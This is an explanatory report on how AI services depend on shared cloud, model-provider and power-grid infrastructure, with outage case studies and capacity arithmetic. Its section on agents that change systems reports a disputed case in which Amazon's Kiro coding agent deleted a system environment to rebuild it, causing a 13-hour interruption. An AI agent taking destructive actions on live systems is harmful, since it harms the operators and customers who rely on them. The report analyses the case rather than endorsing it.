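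Separate regions could not have contained this fault, because the same file went to all of them within minutes. Cloudflare sends it quickly because a staged release would give new bots more time to act. But a file that every machine needs is effectively software, and most companies release software to a few machines first. Cloudflare has promised to check its own files as strictly as those its customers upload.

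Visitors could not load ChatGPT or Anthropic's chatbot Claude for part of that day, although the models behind them had not failed. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, observed server errors rather than broken connections. Some Cloudflare customers were on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, marking them as bots. Sites on that version that blocked bots therefore turned away real people.

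Customers who wanted to route around Cloudflare had to change their settings on a page that uses Cloudflare's own test for human visitors, and that test had failed. Those not already logged in were mostly locked out from 11:30 to 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the page. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes, and a third in February 2026. Haranas reports that in the February outage, a clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses.

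### Larger outages since the middle of 2026

The longest recent failure began on 12 November 2026, when Microsoft's email service stopped for much of the world. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the impact from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next, more than nine hours longer than the AWS event. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) shows a shorter gap in traffic, of almost 18 hours, probably because some functions were still impaired after most traffic had returned. The outage affected companies, schools and, according to CBS News' *Microsoft battling major worldwide outage* (2026), some government operations.

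A combination of conditions triggered the outage, though Microsoft's systems had handled each of them before. A software update from July contained a defect that appeared only under heavy load. In November, nearly 14% of the servers in a network gateway were out of service, which increased the load on each of the others by about 16%. Fifteen hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting service, had moved to the same gateway. When North American traffic reached its daytime peak, servers froze and their load passed to the rest, which froze too. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, reports from a post by the executive Charles Lamanna that the defect spread through the fleet in less than two hours. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, which left each remaining server with at least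 five times its usual load.

Lamanna blamed the missing 14% on an unrelated problem the day before, but Microsoft (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance in its final report. Either way, Microsoft regarded the reduction as safe, and it would have been safe without the defect. Moving the Teams traffic was also a routine resilience measure, so one of the three triggers was a failover.

Recovery was slow for much the same reason as in Virginia. Restarted servers received all the waiting traffic at once, including automatic retries from millions of email programs, and froze again. Engineers had to take large groups of servers, sometimes more than half of those in a region, out of service, correct them and return them gradually. Teams and the file services had recovered sooner by moving to other infrastructure, which email could not do.

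The outage took down Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. It also affected AI companies through their connectors, the links that let a chatbot read a user's email and files. OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) records degraded service for ChatGPT's links to Microsoft, and *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) reports intermittent failures in Claude as well. An assistant that people pay to manage their inbox depends on their email provider far more than a chatbot that answers general questions does. AI systems gain more dependencies of this kind as they do more work inside other companies' software.

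A smaller failure on 29 September directly affected AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), an update in the Sweden Central region cleared stored account data at a busy hour. Requests to the system that supplies this data rose to 20 times their normal level, and the system ran out of network connections. Its servers that could not reach the database failed their health check and restarted, leaving fewer to handle the load. Requests to OpenAI's models in the region failed intermittently for about six hours, although the database was healthy throughout. Recovery began when engineers removed the database connection from the health check.

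In October, an underground cable fault cut mains power to one of Google's three London zones and disrupted services for about six hours. Haranas reports that the outage affected banks, hospitals and courts. Zones are meant to contain this kind of failure, so it seems likely that some of those customers had no working copy in the other two.

### What the remedies cost and what they still share

The cost of protecting a service against a site failure is mostly the cost of idle capacity. To survive the loss of one site out of n, a service needs n/(n − 1) times its normal capacity, which is twice as much with two sites and one and a half times as much with three. This is expensive for AI because the specialised chips that run models cost far more than ordinary servers. A company can recover part of the expense by giving the spare chips work that can wait, such as overnight document processing,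 and stopping that work in an emergency.

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in three zones | About 50% more capacity | The region's control plane, and any war or storm that reaches several zones |
| Reduced standby in a second region | Copies of the data and a few servers | The provider's account system, and a rush for new servers when many customers switch at once |
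| Full copy in a second region | About 100% more capacity | The provider's account system, and software it updates everywhere |
| Full copy at a second provider | About 100% more capacity, and a second version of everything to maintain | Often the network in front, the login company, outside data and the AI model |
| Running without the control plane | Spare servers already switched on, and careful design | Little for a few hours, but settings go out of date and failed machines stay failed |

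The costs in the table are estimates from the capacity formula, and real prices vary with the service. Whether a remedy is worth buying depends on the cost of an outage. Haranas cites a survey by the software company New Relic that puts the average high-impact outage at $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, 14 and a half hours would cost nearly $27 million. A small firm that loses $5,000 an hour and expects one outage of that length every three years has an expected loss of about $24,000 a year, so a second region that added $360,000 to its annual cloud bill would cost far more than it saved. This calculation includes only the firm's own losses. If the servers dispatch robotaxis, other people on the road bear some of the harm, and an operator that does the same calculation will buy too little protection.

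Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in a second region could use them throughout the October 2025 outage, although updates to and from Virginia arrived late. A second region helps less when the provider makes the same change in many regions. On 30 September 2026, a day after the Swedish failure, Microsoft resumed a batch of postponed updates to network gateways and overloaded the control planes of 33 regions. Microsoft Azure told customers that they could have done nothing to avoid it. In February, Microsoft Azure had also reported trouble with virtual servers and identity services in several regions at the same time.

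Two cloud providers seldom fail together, but the benefit of using both depends on whether a service can run on either one. About a week after the AWS outage, Azure went down for about eight hours, disrupting customers that included an airline and an airport, according to CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. A service that could run on either cloud would have lost no time to the two outages, while one with its model on one cloud and its login on the other could have lost more than 22 hours. Many companies that call themselves "multi-cloud" have the second setup because different teams picked different suppliers. Two providers can also have data centers in the same place. Microsoft has a region in the UAE, so a company using it as a second provider there would have been exposed to the same war.

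Running without the control plane probably gives the most protection for the money to a service that only has to survive outages of a few hours. In the September failure, the gateways restarted but could not get their settings from the overloaded control plane. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last working settings from their own storage and reconnected. The control plane took more than three and a half hours longer to recover. Microsoft could have prevented most of that half-hour outage for customers by having the gateways load the stored settings first, at the risk of briefly sending traffic along an outdated route.

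For an AI service, the same approach means keeping enough servers running to handle a busy day, storing addresses and permissions locally, and letting people who are already logged in stay logged in. However, locally stored permissions also keep working for people whose access the company has just withdrawn.

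## Shared AI models that many organisations rely on

A cloud customer can store addresses and permissions on its own machines and keep working for a few hours without the control plane, but it cannot do the same with a rented AI model because it never holds a copy of the model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the model on chips they control, and customers reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The customer's program sends text, the model computes a reply, and the developer usually charges by the amount of text.

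A model is also harder to replace than a server. A program runs much the same way on any suitable server, but two models give different answers to the same request. A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model has to test them again when it switches to another.

Many of the organisations that depend on a model do so indirectly, through several layers of other services. *AI* (2026), a service notice from Duke University's IT office (Duke OIT), lists ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and any "other applications and services that rely on OpenAI models" among the services affected by trouble at OpenAI on 3 September 2026. ITPro, reporting on the same day's outages, described AI as part of firms' operational infrastructure because customer service and software development increasingly run on it.

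### Outages at the model providers

A failure at OpenAI began at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025. A daily operating system update on the servers that hold its AI chips restarted a program that manages network settings. That program conflicted with another on the same servers, and the conflict deleted the servers' routes, the entries that tell a computer where to send data. The chips still worked, but the rest of the system could not reach them.

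Errors were only about 5% at 1:45 a.m., while OpenAI spread the work over its remaining machines. They peaked between 2 and 8 a.m., at about 35% of requests for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. Those hours cover most of the working day in Europe, so the remaining chips could probably handle overnight demand from America but not daytime demand from Europe. OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring the connections, and engineers had to reinstall the affected servers. Full recovery took 15 hours and 24 minutes.

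The outage also affected customers of companies that use OpenAI's services. Prepr, a software maker, posted a notice about its AI features that stayed open for 19 hours and 51 minutes, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025). Prepr posted it about six hours after the fault began and closed it more than ten hours after OpenAI had finished its repairs, probably because its staff closed it the next morning. How long such a notice stays open is therefore a poor measure of how long the features were broken.

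How long an outage lasts depends largely on how easily engineers can reverse its cause. On 24 June 2025, a wrong routing rule sent much of the chat traffic on OpenAI's API to the wrong servers, and most of those requests failed. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) reports that the outage lasted 13 minutes, because engineers only had to delete the rule. In March 2026, a slowdown in Anthropic's internal network disrupted communication between the parts of the system that runs its models. Engineers had to move the work to healthy equipment, and *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notices, gives a duration of 9 hours and 46 minutes.

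Keeping a backup model from the same provider often doesn't help. On 23 November 2026, errors affected all of Anthropic's current models at once, from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes, although Anthropic had deployed a fix after 18 minutes.

Customers can also lose access to models that are working normally. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic ended a first wave of errors after 36 minutes, but a second fault then stopped many users from signing in, starting new chats or uploading files. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) includes the advice "If you're signed in, please don't sign out." Most services recovered within an hour of the first errors, but some messages sent during that hour may be lost.

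Disruptions are becoming more common. Ookla, which measures internet performance, counts the days on which user reports about a service exceed ten times their usual daily level. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), four major AI apps together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Ookla's analyst attributes Claude's figure to rapid adoption. The measure counts complaints, so it can include a day with a short fault at a busy hour and miss one with a long fault at night.

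### Three providers on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot of SpaceXAI, failed within the same few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The table combines start times from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* with the companies' statements in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

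| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 13:23 | Claude starts returning errors |
| About 13:30 | Grok's services start to fail |
| 14:43 | A routing error cuts some users off from ChatGPT and Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI deploys a fix |
| 16:16 | Anthropic's disruption ends |
| About 17:00 | The last of Grok's services recover |

OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors, which it also resolved that day.

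SpaceXAI said that its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". It did not name them, but Anthropic is a likely one, because *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Anthropic attributed its errors only to an "infrastructure issue". IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that customers received a code meaning "Overloaded", which is consistent with a loss of chips.

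The timing also makes a shared site a better explanation for the two outages than coincidence. If Claude and Grok had failed independently on the same day, the chance of the failures starting within seven minutes of each other would have been about 1%. This is not proof, because status pages give only approximate start times and people pay most attention to the coincidences that happen. If the two services did share a site, a customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude would have had separate contracts and instructions for two models that depended on the same building in Memphis.

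ChatGPT's failure came 80 minutes later and has its own stated cause, so it was probably a separate event. Ookla counted 39 disrupted days for Claude and two for ChatGPT in a 90-day quarter. At those rates, both would be disrupted on the same day about once a quarter by chance. If each disruption lasts three hours and starts at a random time, the two would overlap on roughly one in four of those days, or about once a year. They probably overlap more often than that, because faults tend to appear when traffic is heavy.

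### When everyone moves to the second provider

ChatGPT's trouble might also have been caused by people switching to it when they could not use Claude. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, notes that businesses increasingly keep several AI providers as a fallback and that Gemini users also reported problems that morning. If enough customers switch in this way, they spread the failure from one provider to the next, which makes the link between the rivals a logical dependency.

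Suppose provider A fails and provider B normally serves more traffic than A does. If A's normal load is 60% of B's and half of it moves across, B receives 30% extra. The effect depends on how busy B already was:

| B's normal use of its capacity | With 30% extra load | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | Somewhat slower answers |
| 75% | 97.5% | Everyone gets an answer, but waits can become very long |
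| 85% | 110.5% | Almost one request in ten gets no answer |

Provider B can absorb 30% more load only if it normally uses no more than 77% of its capacity (1 ÷ 1.3). In the simplest queueing model, the average response time is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − use), so a rise from 75% to 97.5% makes responses take ten times as long. A provider with thousands of chips would have little delay until it came closer to the limit, but then the delay would grow just as abruptly.

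Automatic retries make the last case look much worse than it is. If each program tries up to three times, B receives attempts equal to about 184% of its capacity, and nearly half of them fail. About 10% of requests still never get an answer, assuming that turning an attempt away takes B no work. In practice, B has to do some work to check the customer's identity, read the request and refuse it, so the real share is higher.

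When an AI provider has an outage and its customers switch to a rival, smaller rivals are more exposed. If provider A is twice the size of provider B, only 15% of A's traffic has to move to B to raise B's load by 30%. To absorb that rise, B would have to keep nearly a quarter of its chips idle, and it would earn nothing from them on days when A is working normally. Postponing overnight jobs would cost B less. If B normally runs at 85% of capacity and overnight jobs make up a fifth of that load, postponing them would reduce its load during the outage from 110.5% of capacity to 93.5%.

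The public record of 3 September does not show an overload of this kind. Claude failed first, so customers switching from ChatGPT or Grok cannot have caused its "Overloaded" errors. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and user reports of problems with Gemini could have come from people whose other tools had stopped working. A customer who wants a dependable fallback should still assume that it will be crowded. Paying the second provider for reserved capacity helps, as does sending it a little real traffic every day. The daily traffic also reveals expired passwords and badly adapted instructions before an emergency.

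### Withdrawal by order

A government order can also make a model unavailable while all the hardware is working. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which the government could in practice delay or stop a model, even though June's executive order called government access to new models before release voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

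The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about 31 times as long as the AWS outage of October 2025. A provider that promises 99.9% availability can be down for just under nine hours a year, so 19 days equals 52 years of permitted downtime. An engineer estimating future downtime from past faults would not have predicted the withdrawal, because no fault occurred.

A model's withdrawal requires different backups from a technical failure. Another cloud region gives no protection against a withdrawal. An older model from the same provider works well, because the order covered only the two most advanced ones, but it would not have helped on 23 November, when all of Anthropic's models returned errors. A second American provider would have helped in June, though it is subject to the same government. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An open-weight model, which anyone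 can download, keeps running on the customer's own machines whatever its developer or an official later decides. The customer must supply its own chips and staff, and usually gets somewhat weaker answers.

The disruption also depends on how quickly a company can replace the model. Suppose a company uses a withdrawn model for 12 tasks, and one team needs two working days per task to adapt and test a substitute. The team would need 24 working days, but the 19-day withdrawal contained only 13 weekdays, so the original would have returned before the team finished. A company that had tested substitutes in advance could have switched the same day.

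### The same mistake in many places

A shared model can also give the same wrong answer to many organisations, and because this is less obvious than an outage, they may all act on it before anyone notices.

Suppose 1,000 companies ask an AI system how to repair a common fault, and each model has a 1% chance of recommending a harmful repair. If every company used an unrelated model, about ten would receive bad advice. If all of them used the same model and it always gave the same answer, there would be a 99% chance that nobody received bad advice and a 1% chance that all 1,000 did. The average is ten in both cases, but ten companies can get help from suppliers and neighbours, while 1,000 companies with the same broken system at once may find every specialist busy. Real cases fall between these extremes, because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question and with random choices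 during generation.

Using different models reduces this risk less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, and matching errors on them do not establish that two models would recommend the same harmful repair.

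Shared blind spots matter most for companies that use one model to check another. If a model makes errors in 500 of 10,000 invoices and an unrelated checker misses one error in ten, 50 bad invoices get through. If the checker shares the first model's blind spots and misses half of the errors, 250 get through. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that reliance on shared models can turn isolated failures into correlated ones, but they offer this as a reason for study and give no measurements.

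### Agents that change the systems they run on

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can cause harm without anyone acting on its advice. Engineers now let agents change settings and release code on the cloud systems that support other services, sometimes including the agents themselves. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) describe an AI system as a stack, with hardware and power at the bottom and agents at the top. They expect most failures to travel upwards because each layer depends on the ones below it, but a poor decision by an agent can also damage the lower layers. Their chapter is conceptual and reports no incidents.

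The most cited case comes from Amazon. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system. Kiro had deleted the system's environment to rebuild it. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving AI tools.

Amazon disputed much of the report. It said the cause was user error, specifically overly broad access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon denied that the second event had affected AWS. It also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone changes a live system.

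A related dispute followed in March, when the Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had linked a run of incidents at Amazon's online shop to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki page. Neither dispute concerns the large AWS outage of October 2025, which Amazon traced to a conflict between ordinary programs.

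In both accounts of the December interruption, an agent deleted something it had permission to delete. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented this, and that a tired engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. But agents can make many more changes than engineers. If engineers make ten live changes a day and one change in 10,000 causes an outage, they cause one about every 1,000 days. If agents make 500 changes a day with the same error rate, they cause one every 20 days. An agent that is as reliable as a person on each change can therefore make a system much less reliable, unless its permissions limit how much a single mistake can destroy.

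### How much coupling and speed AI adds

The broadest assessment of these risks is *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a review by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The researchers screened 250 papers and reports on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, kept 226, and sorted them by five questions: what new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, how attackers get in, how failures spread between systems, who is really in control, and whether organisations can respond.

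The review argues that the four classes of interdependency described by Rinaldi and colleagues miss some of the connections that AI creates in software. In one of its scenarios, an attacker tampers with documents that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, and the error spreads between systems that share no wires or pipes. Rinaldi's cyber class arguably covers this already, because it includes any dependence on information from a network. But the review gives a reason to look for links that a wiring diagram would not show, such as two control rooms consulting the same model or document library.

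Thapa and colleagues argue that failures between physical systems spread over hours, which gives operators time to respond, while AI can spread them at the speed of automation. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to confirm an alarm and stop an agent that makes one change every five seconds. The agent makes 120 changes in that time, but would make only two if it were limited to one change every five minutes. Thapa and colleagues therefore want operators to measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the minutes people spend deciding whether the alarm is real.

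The review draws too strong a contrast with older systems, though. Overloads can spread through a power grid within minutes, and Cloudflare's faulty file reached machines around the world just as quickly without an AI agent deciding anything. The review also warns that AI meant to contain a disturbance can amplify it. Ordinary automation did that in Virginia, when automatic failover removed healthy capacity. These cases make the mechanisms credible, but they do not show that AI has made them worse.

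Only 23 of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed bear on the spread of failures between systems, against 157 on new capabilities. They call the evidence "comparatively sparse" because such cascades are hard to observe, and they write that AI "plausibly" adds new coupling. Their method explains some of the gap. They were looking for security risks and included accidents only where these overlapped with security, so an ordinary outage at a model provider would mostly fall outside the review. Their search also ended in January 2026, before any of the September and November outages.

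### AI as a repair tool

AI can also make outages shorter. Engineers spend much of an incident reading logs and comparing recent changes, and a model can do both quickly. Meta reported in 2024 that it had tested a system that picks out suspicious code changes at the start of an investigation. In past investigations into Meta's main web code, the system's top five suggestions included the true cause 42% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a current system would probably do better.

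Faster recovery can shorten an outage more than faster diagnosis. In the AWS outage in Virginia, an instant diagnosis would have saved only about 6% of the time. In OpenAI's outage of June 2025, engineers started reinstalling servers at 2 a.m. but did not deploy a tool to automate the remaining work until 6:49 a.m. The system was close to full recovery by 8 a.m., so having that tool ready at the start might have saved several hours. Writing and rehearsing such tools before an emergency is a good job for an AI agent, because people have time to check the result.

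Letting an agent carry out repairs on a live system could save even more time, but it risks another outage like the one in December. If a company has 12 two-hour outages a year and agents shorten them by a quarter, it saves six hours a year. If the agents also cause one 13-hour outage every two years, they add six and a half hours a year. An agent with full read-only access avoids causing such outages and keeps much of the time savings.

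A company whose product depends on a shared AI model also needs its repair assistant to work when that model is down. On 3 September, a team that ran both its product and its repair assistant on Claude would have lost both for almost three hours. Running the assistant on another provider's model costs little, because a single team needs far less capacity than the product does.

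## Data centres and the power grid

Power failures can spread from the grid to AI systems, as one did to a robotaxi fleet in the San Francisco blackout. Switching to another AI provider does not help if neither provider's data centre has power, so operators equip large sites with batteries and diesel generators. This equipment protects the computers well, but when many data centres switch to backup power at the same moment, the sudden loss of thousands of megawatts of demand disturbs the grid. This has happened in northern Virginia three times since July 2024, most recently when sites drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected in about a minute and a half.

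### Batteries, flywheels and counters

A short circuit, or fault, on a transmission line lowers the voltage nearby until circuit breakers disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, are temporary, so the breakers automatically reconnect the line to test whether the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, the voltage dips again and the breakers disconnect the line again. After a few attempts, they leave it off.

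A server can run on the charge stored in its own power supply for only about 20 milliseconds, so a 60-millisecond dip could crash it. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over before that happens. The review NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three arrangements that behave differently afterwards:

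| Equipment or setting | During the dip | Return to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Static UPS | A battery supplies the computers | Automatic, soon after the voltage recovers |
| Rotary UPS | A flywheel supplies them while a diesel engine starts | Usually by hand |
| Dip counter, added to a static UPS | After a set number of dips, typically three in a minute, the site moves to backup | By hand |

The batteries only need to last until the site's generators start. Staff may notice nothing but a log entry, because the computers never lose power.

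If a large data centre disconnects from the grid and generators keep producing as before, the surplus energy speeds up their rotors and the frequency rises above its normal 60 Hz. Voltage also rises, because the lines carry less current and so lose less voltage, and because the capacitor banks that the utility switched on to support voltage under heavy demand are still pushing it up.

Ride-through is the ability to stay connected during such a dip, or at least to return as soon as it ends. A static UPS without a counter comes close to this. With the other two arrangements, a dip of a twentieth of a second can leave a data centre running on diesel for hours.

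### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device called a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in the area of the Virginia utility Dominion. At each end of the line, the breakers tried to reclose three times. The first attempts at the two ends coincided, so the original fault and the failed attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The dips lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds each, about a third of a second in total, and the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

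In one incident, data centres drawing about 1,500 MW were disconnected from the grid by their own controls, not by utility equipment, during a series of voltage dips. About 1,260 MW of that load dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to counters in the controls that had recorded three dips. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Its voltage rose to 1.07 times the normal value before operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks.

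The dips came in three pairs, at 0 and 0.5 seconds, 16 and 21 seconds, and 76 and 82 seconds. If the utility had left just over a minute between pairs, a counter set to three dips a minute would never have triggered. The sequence would have taken about 130 seconds instead of 82, and the line would have stayed out of service longer after a temporary fault. The loss depended on two timers that nobody had compared, the utility's reclosing delay and the counter's one-minute window. NERC advises utilities to consider this risk when they set their reclosing schemes.

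### February 2025 and July 2026

On 17 February 2025, another transfer in Dominion's area removed about 1,500 MW of load, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines. PJM runs the grid in Dominion's area and in all or part of a dozen other states.

The largest load transfer so far came on 22 July 2026, after a conductor on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia pulled free of the metal sleeve that held it at 7:56 a.m. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings, which attribute the failure to an overheated sleeve and badly tightened bolts. The protection worked as designed and cleared each fault within two or three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds).

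| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dips, in seconds after the first fault | 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76, 82 | 0, about 1, 16, 21, 76, 81 |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return | Hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

The breakers operated with nearly the same timing in both events. Dominion logged the first loss of 2,970 MW at 24 seconds, shortly after the third and fourth dips, as expected from counters set to three. Neither PJM nor Dominion has named counters as the cause, and PJM says only that the transfer was probably due to poor ride-through.

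A second group of data centres, drawing 1,099 MW, disconnected at 91 seconds. PJM attributes this to high voltage caused by the first group's disconnection. The last two voltage dips, only 10 and 15 seconds earlier, may have contributed. One data centre also fed current back into the faulted line three times.

The published totals differ slightly. The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but demand fell by 3,869 MW in Dominion's zone and by 3,779 MW across PJM. Some sites may have reconnected before others disconnected, and demand elsewhere changes from minute to minute. The timing differs too, as PJM's readings show the full drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second loss in Dominion's log.

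By any of these figures, Dominion's zone lost more than a fifth of its demand. The lost demand was also about 38% of the roughly 10,000 MW that PJM supplies to large computing sites across its territory.

### What the frequency implies

In 2024, the loss of 1,500 MW raised the frequency by 0.047 Hz. If the response were proportional, a loss of 3,800 MW would have raised it by

0.047 × 3,800 ÷ 1,500 = 0.119 Hz

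to 60.119 Hz. The measured peak was 60.092 Hz, so the rise was only 77% of the forecast. Put another way, it took about 3,200 MW to move the frequency by 0.1 Hz in 2024 and about 4,100 MW in 2026.

The two-stage departure could explain the gap. The first loss of 2,970 MW alone would have raised the frequency by 0.093 Hz, almost exactly the measured value. But if PJM's timing is right and all the demand left within a few seconds of 7:56:45, the match is a coincidence. Generators may also have responded more strongly to the larger disturbance, since many of them ignore deviations below roughly 0.036 Hz and so resist small rises less than large ones. The number of generators running also differs between a July evening and a July morning. Two events are too few to distinguish between these explanations, so any forecast based on them needs a wide margin.

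Rules for the eastern grid let high-frequency protection disconnect generators only above 60.5 Hz. At the two measured rates, reaching that level would take a sudden loss of about 16,000 to 21,000 MW of demand, so in July 2026 the frequency was far from a dangerous level.

PJM expects up to 30,000 MW of additional large computing sites by 2030. If 38% of a 40,000 MW total disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 15,000 MW of demand and its frequency would rise by 0.37 to 0.48 Hz, just short of the limit. A single fault is unlikely to cause this, because a deep voltage dip reaches only the surrounding region. The risk depends on how much of the new demand is built close together, and data centres tend to cluster.

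### Voltage, and the risk of a loop

Voltage is the more immediate concern because it has already caused a second wave of disconnections. That wave removed 1,099 MW, or 37% of the 2,970 MW lost in the first. If each wave had raised the voltage enough to cause another 37% as large, the total loss would have levelled off at about 4,700 MW (2,970 ÷ 0.63), as losses do in the inoperability model. On 22 July the losses stopped after the second wave, as capacitor banks disconnected automatically and operators took further steps to lower the voltage.

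Generators also hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. One near the fault absorbed 266 megavolt-amperes of it. If a generator absorbs too much, its own protection may disconnect it. The voltage then rises again, and more generators or data centres may disconnect. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after a cascade of this type, in which generators disconnected because of high voltage and each disconnection drove the voltage higher, according to the investigation by Europe's grid operators. Nobody has reported that the Virginia events made a generator disconnect.

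The return of this demand is also risky. PJM turned down its generators to match the lower demand and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, against the 30 that the standard allows. If the demand had returned evenly over half an hour, it would have grown by about 127 MW a minute. If all 3,800 MW had returned at once just after the generators had slowed, PJM would have had a shortage as large as the earlier surplus. NERC warned of this risk after the 2024 event.

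### How serious the events were

PJM's descriptions have become more alarming. In August it reported no significant effects on reliability. In September its operations chief, David Souder, called such events "unsustainable", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) reports that the transfers "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid", but PJM was requesting new rules at the time and so had a reason to stress the danger. The measurements have not changed since August, and they support the milder description of the day itself. Souder's concern is with the trend, and the evidence supports it, because the largest loss grew two and a half times in two years.

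The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) makes a similar distinction for 2024, when neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level. Grid planners have always prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station, but they had not planned for losing this much demand in response to one fault. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, goes further and agrees with NERC that action is urgently needed.

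The sharper disagreement is about the cause. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, called the data centres "too sensitive" and said they disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, disagrees about the 2024 event. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary he wrote in a personal capacity for POWER Magazine, he blames two uncoordinated protection schemes, the utility's reclosing and the data centres' counters. The 2024 timings support him, since 84% of the loss came at the third dip. The evidence from July 2026 is more mixed, because one group of sites disconnected when the voltage rose, which fits Bernabeu's description better.

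### How much of this was AI

The official accounts don't give AI's share of the lost demand. NERC describes the 2024 loss as "exclusively" data-centre load, a category that includes ordinary cloud computing, websites and storage. The clusters in northern Virginia developed around those uses, so AI may well have been a minority of the load, at least in 2024.

Whether servers run AI or ordinary computing hardly matters for ride-through, because the UPS reacts to the voltage. AI matters more because it adds to the growth in demand and creates a separate problem that ordinary computing rarely causes on this scale.

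In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then wait together while they exchange results. The site's power demand therefore falls and rises with every step, often every second or few seconds. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported such fluctuations of the order of tens of megawatts.

If a cluster draws 300 MW while computing and 40% less for 0.3 seconds in every two-second step, its demand drops by 120 MW and recovers 30 times a minute. Generators in distant parts of a grid naturally swing slightly against each other, typically from once every several seconds to a couple of times a second. A large load that varies at the same rate can make those swings grow.

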